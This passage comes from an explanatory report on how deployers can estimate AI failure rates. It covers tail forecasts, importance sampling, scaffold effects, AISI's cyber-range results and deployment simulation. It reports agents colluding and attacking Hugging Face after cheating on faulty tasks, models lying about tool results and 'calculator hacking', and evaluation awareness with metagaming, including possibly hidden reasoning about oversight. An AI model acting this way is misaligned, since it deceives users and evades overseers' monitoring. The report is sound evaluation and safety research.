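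The forecast uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It then assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. A Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the maximum of a large sample tends towards, has a tail like this. The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of queries. Under this forecast, −log p for the highest-scoring query shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold.

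As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least one in 10,000. The value of −ln p falls by a third between these two levels, from 13.8 to 9.2, so the forecast reduces it by another third for each further tenfold drop in the share of queries.

| Share of queries | Number of queries that should include one | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
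|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| Top 0.01% | 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| Top 0.001% | 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |

In this example, the worst of 100,000 deployment queries would produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, although no test query was likely to produce it even once in several thousand tries.

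Estimating expected harm requires the average over all queries, not just the maximum. Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when users ask each query once. If the line in the example holds, that probability is about 12% for 100,000 queries, and the ten riskiest queries contribute more than half of it. The rule of three, applied to 1,000 test queries that produced no failures, would allow as many as 300 failures in the same 100,000 queries.

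The forecast gives a much lower figure because it assumes that the line continues beyond the data. It is also sensitive to small errors in the test. The top 0.1% of 1,000 queries is a single query, and if its elicitation probability were a third as large or three times as large, the forecast would change from 1.7% to 0.3% or 6%. Using ten queries, as Jones and colleagues do, reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

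They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using queries that another model wrote to obtain information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, were too low 72% of the time.

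The average error of the Gumbel forecasts was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Most of these experiments counted only one exact sentence, not other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The method can also forecast failures with users who mean no harm. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those businesses give a model, such as to act as a health assistant. They then forecast how high any set would push the model's probability of choosing a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points on the questions where a developer would most need a forecast, those where no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%.

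### Tests of the forecast since 2025

In the most thorough later test, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the method's forecasts were too low for all eleven open models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic prompts from real users and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. In one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

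Schwarzer and Niekum explain why forecasts can be too high or too low. Random variation in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the slight overestimates Jones and colleagues found. If the tail curves away from the straight line, the error can go in either direction.

The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of query that is missing from the test. Suppose one query in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million queries would probably include none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would include about 100. If a model's scores on common queries are a poor guide to its scores on rare ones, no method of extrapolation can correct the error.

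Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model instead, so that its tail follows the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error to about a third. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, and warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score less informative.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had more success with a related forecast. They took 309 harmful requests, had a model reword each one 25 times, and used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easier because they split the rewordings at random, which would have put versions of nearly every request in both groups.

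An estimate based on a single wording of a request can miss almost all of the risk. In the same study, the model Phi-4 had about a one in a million probability of giving a harmful answer to one request, but an ordinary rewording raised that probability to 19%.

### Sampling where failures are likely

In stratified sampling, evaluators can test the riskiest strata more heavily to find more failures, then reweight the results to estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose 2% of the pharmacy's questions concern premature babies, and the assistant fails on 0.5% of these but on only 1 in 100,000 of the others. The overall failure rate is then about 1.1 in 10,000. A random test of 3,000 questions has a 72% chance of finding no failures. A test that devotes 2,000 of the 3,000 questions to premature babies would find about ten.

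This gives a good estimate for the risky group but not for the others. If the remaining 1,000 questions produce no failures, the failure rate among them could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three, far above the 1.1 in 10,000 that the pharmacy is trying to measure. The pharmacy therefore needs other evidence that ordinary questions are safe, such as results from earlier versions or a much larger automated test.

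Groups can also consist of users. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the probability of a safety violation per turn of conversation when a stated fraction of users are hostile. If 1 user in 10,000 is hostile and 1% of hostile users' turns cause a violation, they add one violation per million turns overall, assuming they send as many messages on average as other users. The fraction of users who are hostile has to come from a source outside the test.

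When evaluators have tried every prompt a few times and seen no failures, they have to decide which prompts to try again. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) bases this decision on the early results and similarities between prompts.

Importance sampling changes the model instead of the mix of cases. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's. Suppose 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the weights on those answers average 1/2,000. The original model's rate of harmful answers is then 0.2 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. At these rates, 500 answers from the altered model would include about 100 harmful ones, while 500 from the original would probably include none.

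With this method, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed that trying each request only once can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random tries per request.

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model rarely fails in some way that the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. A sample may miss that kind of failure, making the estimate too low, or include one example with a very large weight. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies importance sampling to test questions, limits the weights by mixing in ordinary cases. If a tenth of the sample comes from the ordinary distribution,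 no weight can exceed ten.

Angell and colleagues tested only small open models on single questions. They also needed access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to build an altered version, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet can't do. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for an altered model by sampling only from the original and devoting more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. However, it identifies those answers from the model's internal representations, which an outside customer can't normally see either.

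*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how often a model produces rare, extreme behaviour, using only prompts and responses. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most severe behaviour, generates variations on them and repeats. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent the worst 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues could estimate how often models produced extremely long answers, and they applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a mathematical procedure generated the prompts, so they describe the probabilities as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". They also note that deployment simulation, which uses realistic conversations, loses precision when failures are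 rare.

Better estimates for individual queries could also improve the forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its own estimates as inputs to the method of Jones and colleagues, who mostly had to rely on the probability of one exact sentence. This would make the points on the line more accurate, but the forecasts would still depend on the line continuing beyond those points.

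### Attackers and shared causes

An analyst who applies any of these results to a deployment usually assumes that the deployment's queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, that users don't adapt to the model's replies, and that cases are independent. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test changes in the distribution or attackers who adapt. They also tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, so a forecast for billions of queries goes well beyond their evidence.

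In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 queries produced the behaviour 1.7% of the time. This matters little if someone sends that query once, but an attacker who finds it and repeats it 100 times has an 81% chance of success. For misuse, a forecast based on random queries is therefore closer to a minimum than to an average.

The assumption of independence failed in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 then joined one attack.

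These agents had a lot in common. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and began looking for ways to cheat. They also used the same internal software service, through which they discovered each other. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents also influenced each other directly. More than 50 were participating within hours of the first message, and one agent assigned work to many others. METR found that together they achieved things none could have achieved alone.

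Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents at once, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, and the chance of more than ten is about 1 in 100 million. If the agents all fail or all succeed together, the chance of any failure falls to 1 in 1,000, but a failure then involves all 1,000 agents. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. A company that could easily handle one failure might not survive 1,000, so it needs to know how failures cluster as well as how many to expect.

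The incident also affects how evaluators should count cases, because a run of thousands of agents that share a model, a system and a faulty test may be closer to one trial than to thousands. Testing agents one at a time cannot show what they would do if they found each other. A single incident can't establish how often such groups form, and METR notes that its records were incomplete and that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them.

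Shared causes can affect a hospital even if its assistant never communicates with another model. An error in the drug database could produce the same wrong answer to every question about one medicine, and a faulty software update could affect every ward on the same day. For failures like these, the hospital should count updates rather than questions. If it has installed 12 updates without such a failure, the chance of one with each new update could still be as high as 22% by the exact form of the rule of three, even if the assistant has answered 50,000 questions correctly in the meantime.

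## Adjusting for scaffolds, tools and test conditions

The bounds and forecasts in the previous section apply to a model as its evaluators ran it. A hospital will run the same model inside different software, with different tools and limits, and these differences can change how often it succeeds.

### What a score belongs to

A language model on its own only produces text. To search patient records or attack a test network, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. A test score therefore measures how a model performs with a particular scaffold and budget under particular test conditions.

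Changing the scaffold can overturn a ranking. In *The Offensive Frontier*, the consultancy Booz Allen rates models on how well they carry out cyber operations in a live environment, using network traffic and computer logs rather than the models' own accounts. Of the 18 models tested, only Claude Mythos finished breaking into the network, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). A low-cost scaffold then closed the gap between Claude Mythos and other models.

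Test results also depend on the model's budget, which evaluators usually measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports success on 70 short cyber tasks with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In the much longer test described below, the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had applied the 2.5 million limit to that test, it would probably have recorded mostly failures.

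The number of attempts can change a score just as much. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, it will solve 83% of tasks at least once in five attempts. If it always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, its score after five attempts is still 30%. A deployer who knows only the five-attempt score can't work out the single-attempt rate.

A model can appear less capable than it is if its token budget is too small. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models with a token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then mistakenly treated those failures as a key finding about the models.

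### Too much elicitation, too little, or the wrong conditions

Evaluators may elicit more capability from a model than its users will in deployment. They can spend weeks improving prompts and allow many attempts, while a model deployed as a pharmacy assistant may get one attempt with a standard prompt. An estimate of dangerous capability will then be too high for that deployment, especially if its users are novices, who often elicit less than the model's full capability. The same test will underestimate the pharmacy assistant's rate of ordinary errors, because a scaffold that helps a model perform at its best also reduces its mistakes.

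Evaluators may also underestimate a dangerous capability because they elicit less of it than later users will. Attackers can keep improving a scaffold for months after a model's release. When AISI used models to look for faults in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human work, such as having a person guide the model, gave more conclusive results.

A deployment may also lack the test conditions, and better elicitation does not correct for this. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The second score would be more informative for an organisation that fixes old flaws promptly.

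Tests also often leave out defenders. Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) explains that older hacking exercises were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly, so AISI began building larger simulated networks with defensive tools. These are still simulations, and the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) cautions that synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

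### AISI's hardest cyber range

All these gaps affect a result that AISI published on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range to date, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak route for models to find. Each model had one goal, to gain administrative control of the research systems, and received no human help.

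GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's view that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The five hours in the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

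By the same calculation that gives the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. That range applies only to repeated attacks on this network under these conditions. AISI could not learn how much success varies between networks by doing more runs on the same one.

The conditions differed from those in a real organisation in several ways:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public deployment.
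- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for an attack and responding to it.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI treats the starting position as one of assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. This gave the models fewer possible ways in, but also less to search through.
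- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and one standard Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI expects better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human steering the model could improve them. But the floor applies only to this range, and the models could succeed less often against a network with an alert security team.

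*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, gives some reason to expect that. It reports average success of 100% on network attack challenges but only 52% on evasion, which matters more when someone is watching. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's later result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two organisations used different targets and AISI's models had a head start.

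The table lists conclusions that a power utility or a hospital might draw from the AISI result.

| Conclusion | Justified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some models can find their own way through a carefully secured network | Yes | Both Astra models did so in every completed run, with no planted route |
| An intruder with a foothold might need little money or skill to go further | Yes, if safeguards are absent and nobody responds | The median run cost $168 and needed no human help |
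| A model that failed the range is safe | No | A larger budget or a better scaffold might change the result |
| A model could get in from the internet | No | The setup error gave the models a head start |
| Our security team would miss the attack | No | The range had no security team |
| Any subscriber could do this with the public model | No | AISI switched the safeguards off |
| An attack would cut off power or interrupt care | No | The goal was control of research computers, and AISI did not test for real damage |
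| We have a particular probability of a breach this year | No | The test involved one network and no data on how many attackers would try |

A utility can reasonably use the result to re-examine any risk assessment that assumes an intruder needs a skilled team to move through the network. It can't use the 100% success rate as the probability that an attack on its own network would succeed. AISI plans to make the next version easier to interpret by separately testing attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start with a foothold inside it.

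### Benchmark scores and real work

A benchmark's tasks can also differ from a deployment's. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single index and separately tests models on its own staff's work. In November 2026, Epoch tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on that work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index.

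In the previous round, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, meaning that their work met 65% of the items on a marking sheet that Epoch would apply to a human employee. But Hong and colleagues say that if a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task. An analyst therefore can't treat 65% as the share of work that was usable, or subtract it from 100% to get a failure rate.

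One reason high benchmark scores don't carry over to this work is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. A single index can also hide differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable leads on software engineering by 167 to 164.

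Benchmarks built from professional work have the same problem. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design, but rated it poorly on software engineering. A hospital choosing between models would need to compare them on hospital work.

### Predicting the result in an untested scaffold

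If evaluators have run a model in several scaffolds, an analyst can use the variation between them to predict the range of results in a new one. A suitable tool is a multilevel logistic model, which is related to the regression that pollsters use for small districts. It converts each success rate p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that predictions always stay between 0% and 100%. In its simplest form, the model is:

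**logit(success rate in scaffold j) = μ + u_j, with u_j drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ**

Here μ is the logit of the success rate in a typical scaffold, and the random effect u_j is the difference between scaffold j's logit and μ. The standard deviation of these random effects, σ, measures how much the logit varies between scaffolds.

Suppose evaluators run one model in five scaffolds, with 200 randomly chosen tasks in each, and it succeeds on 12%, 22%, 30%, 40% and 54% of them. The logits of these success rates are −1.99, −1.27, −0.85, −0.41 and 0.16, with a mean of −0.87 (a success rate of about 30%) and a variance of 0.67. About 0.03 of the variance comes from the random choice of tasks. The remaining 0.64 comes from the scaffolds, so σ is √0.64, or 0.8.

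An untested scaffold has a 90% chance of falling within 1.645 standard deviations of μ. For a typical success rate of 30%, the calculation is:

**−0.85 ± 1.645 × 0.8 = −2.16 to 0.47, which converts back to 10% to 62%**

This is a prediction interval for one new scaffold. Adding thousands of tasks to each test would barely narrow it, because nearly all of its width comes from differences between scaffolds.

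The calculation also treats μ and σ as known, but five scaffolds are too few to measure σ well. These results are consistent with any σ from about 0.5 to 2.4. Using a t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal, accounts for this uncertainty and widens the interval to roughly 6% to 73%.

The same σ can apply to other starting rates. In the pharmacy example, the model made up an answer 2% of the time when a file lacked the necessary fact. If σ is 0.8 for that behaviour too, the 90% interval for a new scaffold is 0.5% to 7%. All else equal, the expected number of injuries per year would be between 0.14 and 1.8, instead of a single estimate of 0.5.

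An analyst who needs one number for expected harm should use the average rate over scaffolds, which is higher than the typical rate when failures are uncommon. For very rare failures and a σ of 0.8, the average is about 1.4 times the typical rate. The estimate for misuse should be higher still, because attackers can choose their scaffold. An attacker who tries ten scaffolds from the 30% example and keeps the best could expect a success rate of around 60%.

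Scaffold effects also make capability thresholds less reliable. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests plotting success against task difficulty and setting a model's level where success falls to a chosen rate, such as 10%. Irregular acknowledges that this discards information, and says threat modelling is still needed to decide which level is dangerous. Suppose the chosen rate is 10%, and a model in a typical scaffold succeeds on 5% of tasks at some difficulty. An evaluator would conclude that the model hasn't reached that level, but with a σ of 0.8, about one scaffold in six would raise its success above 10%.

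### Limits of the prediction

The model assumes that the new scaffold resembles a random draw from those tested. This is doubtful if evaluators built all five for the best possible performance and the hospital's supplier built its own to be cheap and fast. An analyst can add features such as the token budget or the number of retries to the equation, but five scaffolds provide enough data for at most one.

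Undesired behaviour needs its own μ and σ. Booz Allen's index measures ability, so it can't show whether the scaffold that closed the gap also made models more likely to exceed their instructions. Ability and undesired behaviour can change independently. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something undesired at each step. A scaffold that stops after five steps gives a 0.5% chance per task, and one that allows 50 steps gives 4.9%, even if both finish the same share of tasks. A scaffold that asks a person to approve each action might reduce the harm without changing the model's behaviour.

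Some features can also create failures that no earlier scaffold allowed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 found a way to communicate, and σ estimated from agents working alone would not have included the effect of that communication.

### When to run the test again

Whether a prediction is good enough depends on the decision. If the pharmacy could tolerate made-up answers to 10% of questions with missing facts, the whole interval of 0.5% to 7% would be acceptable. With a limit of 3%, it should repeat the test in its own scaffold, because the true rate could be above or below the limit.

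For common outcomes, repeating the test in the real scaffold takes little effort compared with the precision it adds. If the model succeeds on 30% of 200 tasks, the 90% interval is about 25% to 35%, compared with 10% to 62% from the prediction. With only 50 tasks, the interval would still narrow to about 19% to 41%.

Rarer failures take more test cases to measure. A σ of 0.8 leaves a rare failure rate uncertain by a factor of 3.7 in each direction, and a new test needs about three failures to estimate the rate at least as precisely. That takes about 150 cases if the failure rate is 2%, but about 30,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. A hospital that can't run that many has to keep the wide interval or concentrate its tests on the riskiest cases.

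The hospital should always repeat the test if its scaffold has an important feature that none of the tested scaffolds had, such as permission to place orders, memory between sessions or contact with other agents. It should also repeat the test after a major change to the model or the scaffold. The safest place to run it is an isolated copy of the hospital's systems, though simulated tool responses may have to replace some connections.

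The earlier results are still useful after a local test because the multilevel model can combine them with the new ones. If the typical success rate elsewhere is 30%, σ is 0.8 and the hospital's 50 tasks give 40%, the combined estimate is about 39%. The local tasks get almost nine-tenths of the weight, no matter how many tasks the evaluators ran in other scaffolds.

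## Estimating failure rates by simulating the deployment

A hospital that repeats a test in its own scaffold still needs questions that resemble ordinary use if it wants to learn how often the model will misbehave in practice. Most propensity tests use difficult or artificial prompts instead.

### Why hard prompts do not give a rate

OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, include results on "Challenging Prompts", which are real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the prompts about harassment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) found that the same model produced harassing content in about 63 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary ChatGPT use, so the failure rate on the test prompts was about 330 times the rate in ordinary use.

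Dividing every test score by 330 wouldn't give accurate rates for real use, because the ratio of score to real rate varies by behaviour. It was about 1,200 for violent content and 61 for sexual content. The model gave unsafe replies to 17% of the hard prompts about violence and 7% of those about sex, but in real use disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violent content. It gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent crime, yet it helped with such crimes in 11 of every 100,000 real replies.

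The ratios vary because OpenAI selected these prompts for having caused failures, so we can't tell from their number how many similar messages caused none. Hard prompts are still useful for finding and fixing faults. OpenAI built tests from incidents involving a model that works on long tasks, and found that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use.

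### Replaying past conversations

Deployment simulation uses a random sample of real conversations. It has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
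4. The researchers fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count the replies it flags. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, they apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The forecast needs no reweighting as long as people keep using the product in the same way, because the sample already contains each kind of conversation in its usual proportion. Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply per conversation, so the earlier replies came from the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

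The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A GPT-5 model graded the replies for 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the April forecasts. The team later corrected two errors in the figures it compared these forecasts with, both of which had made the simulation look better.

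### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. There were only 13 cases in which the behaviour also had a Challenging Prompts score and its real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six Challenging Prompts misses concerned extremism, on which every model had scored 0%, so the scores could not show a change. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

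Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those where the rate changed little, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts were right in 16.

Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecast rates with the measured rates and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The measured rates ranged from less than 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, so the correlation mainly shows that the method can tell common behaviours from rare ones. Dividing every forecast by ten would leave the correlation unchanged. The typical error is more useful to a deployer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which means a forecast of about 7 or 15 per 100,000 when the true rate is 10. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

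A developer that has real rates for earlier models can also turn hard-prompt scores into rates. Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each behaviour to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. The simulation came closer to the measured rate than the line did for six of the nine behaviours they could compare. For non-violent crime, the line gave 0.7 per 100,000 and the simulation gave 12.0, while the measured rate was 11.4.

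The simulation did not beat a much cheaper method, which is to assume that each behaviour will be as common as it was in the last release. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that it would. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome:

**score = −[K × ln q + (N − K) × ln(1 − q)] ÷ N**

Here q is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies checked and K is the number that showed the behaviour. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). The table shows some of its successes and failures, with rates given per 100,000 replies.

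| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Simulation is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one. Its estimates were closer to the new model's actual rates than the last release's rates were for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a forecast based on the old rate could not have shown. In the overall score, that success almost exactly offset simulation's failure on invented facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most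 of the remaining gap between simulation and the old rates, which scored better.

Simulation can reveal a new kind of failure and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common it will be. One example is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated replies would have caught this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. But the forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. For the bank in the earlier example, with 400,000 questions a year, an error like this would mean expecting 7 cases and getting 141.

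### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

**forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on old conversations ÷ rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations ÷ real rate)**

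All the rates are for GPT-5.4, and all except the real rate come from simulation. The first ratio measures the effect of the change in conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel out, so a forecast may be accurate partly by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounts for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from the real product's. They have since fixed this.

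Before a hospital changes models, it can check its simulated environment by replaying its logs with its current model and comparing the failure rate with the one in the logs. If the replay produces half as many made-up answers as the logs contain, the hospital should find out why before it trusts a forecast for the new model.

Changes in conversations are harder to control. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed its standing instructions for the models. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations. They checked their GPT-5.4 forecasts against only two weeks of use, so a hospital that scales such a rate up to a year is assuming that it holds for much longer than they tested.

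Neither ratio can reveal an error in the grading. If the grader misses half of all dangerous answers both in the simulation and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. To detect this, a hospital would need pharmacists to grade a sample of the same answers, including some the grader had passed.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. Replayed conversations reduce this problem because they look like real use.

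Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations. The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests largely came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

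A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. These statements appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. Metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment test runs and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real ones.

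The last two measures work only if the model writes such thoughts down. In March 2026, OpenAI described a test that tempts a model to falsify records. Between a late stage of o3's training and its release, metagaming in this test fell from 55% of runs to 3%, and misconduct fell from 95% to 1%. The researchers could not tell whether the model had started behaving well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. In another test, metagaming and misconduct both increased. Analysts therefore can't apply a standard discount to test scores to correct for evaluation awareness.

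A model may also write that it is in a test when it is in real use. According to a reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, this happens in both real and simulated use when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly.

### Simulating the tools

Tools make replay much harder. If a model searches a patient's record, the result depends on what the record contained that day, and the new model may run a search the old one never tried. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the harm the forecast is meant to prevent.

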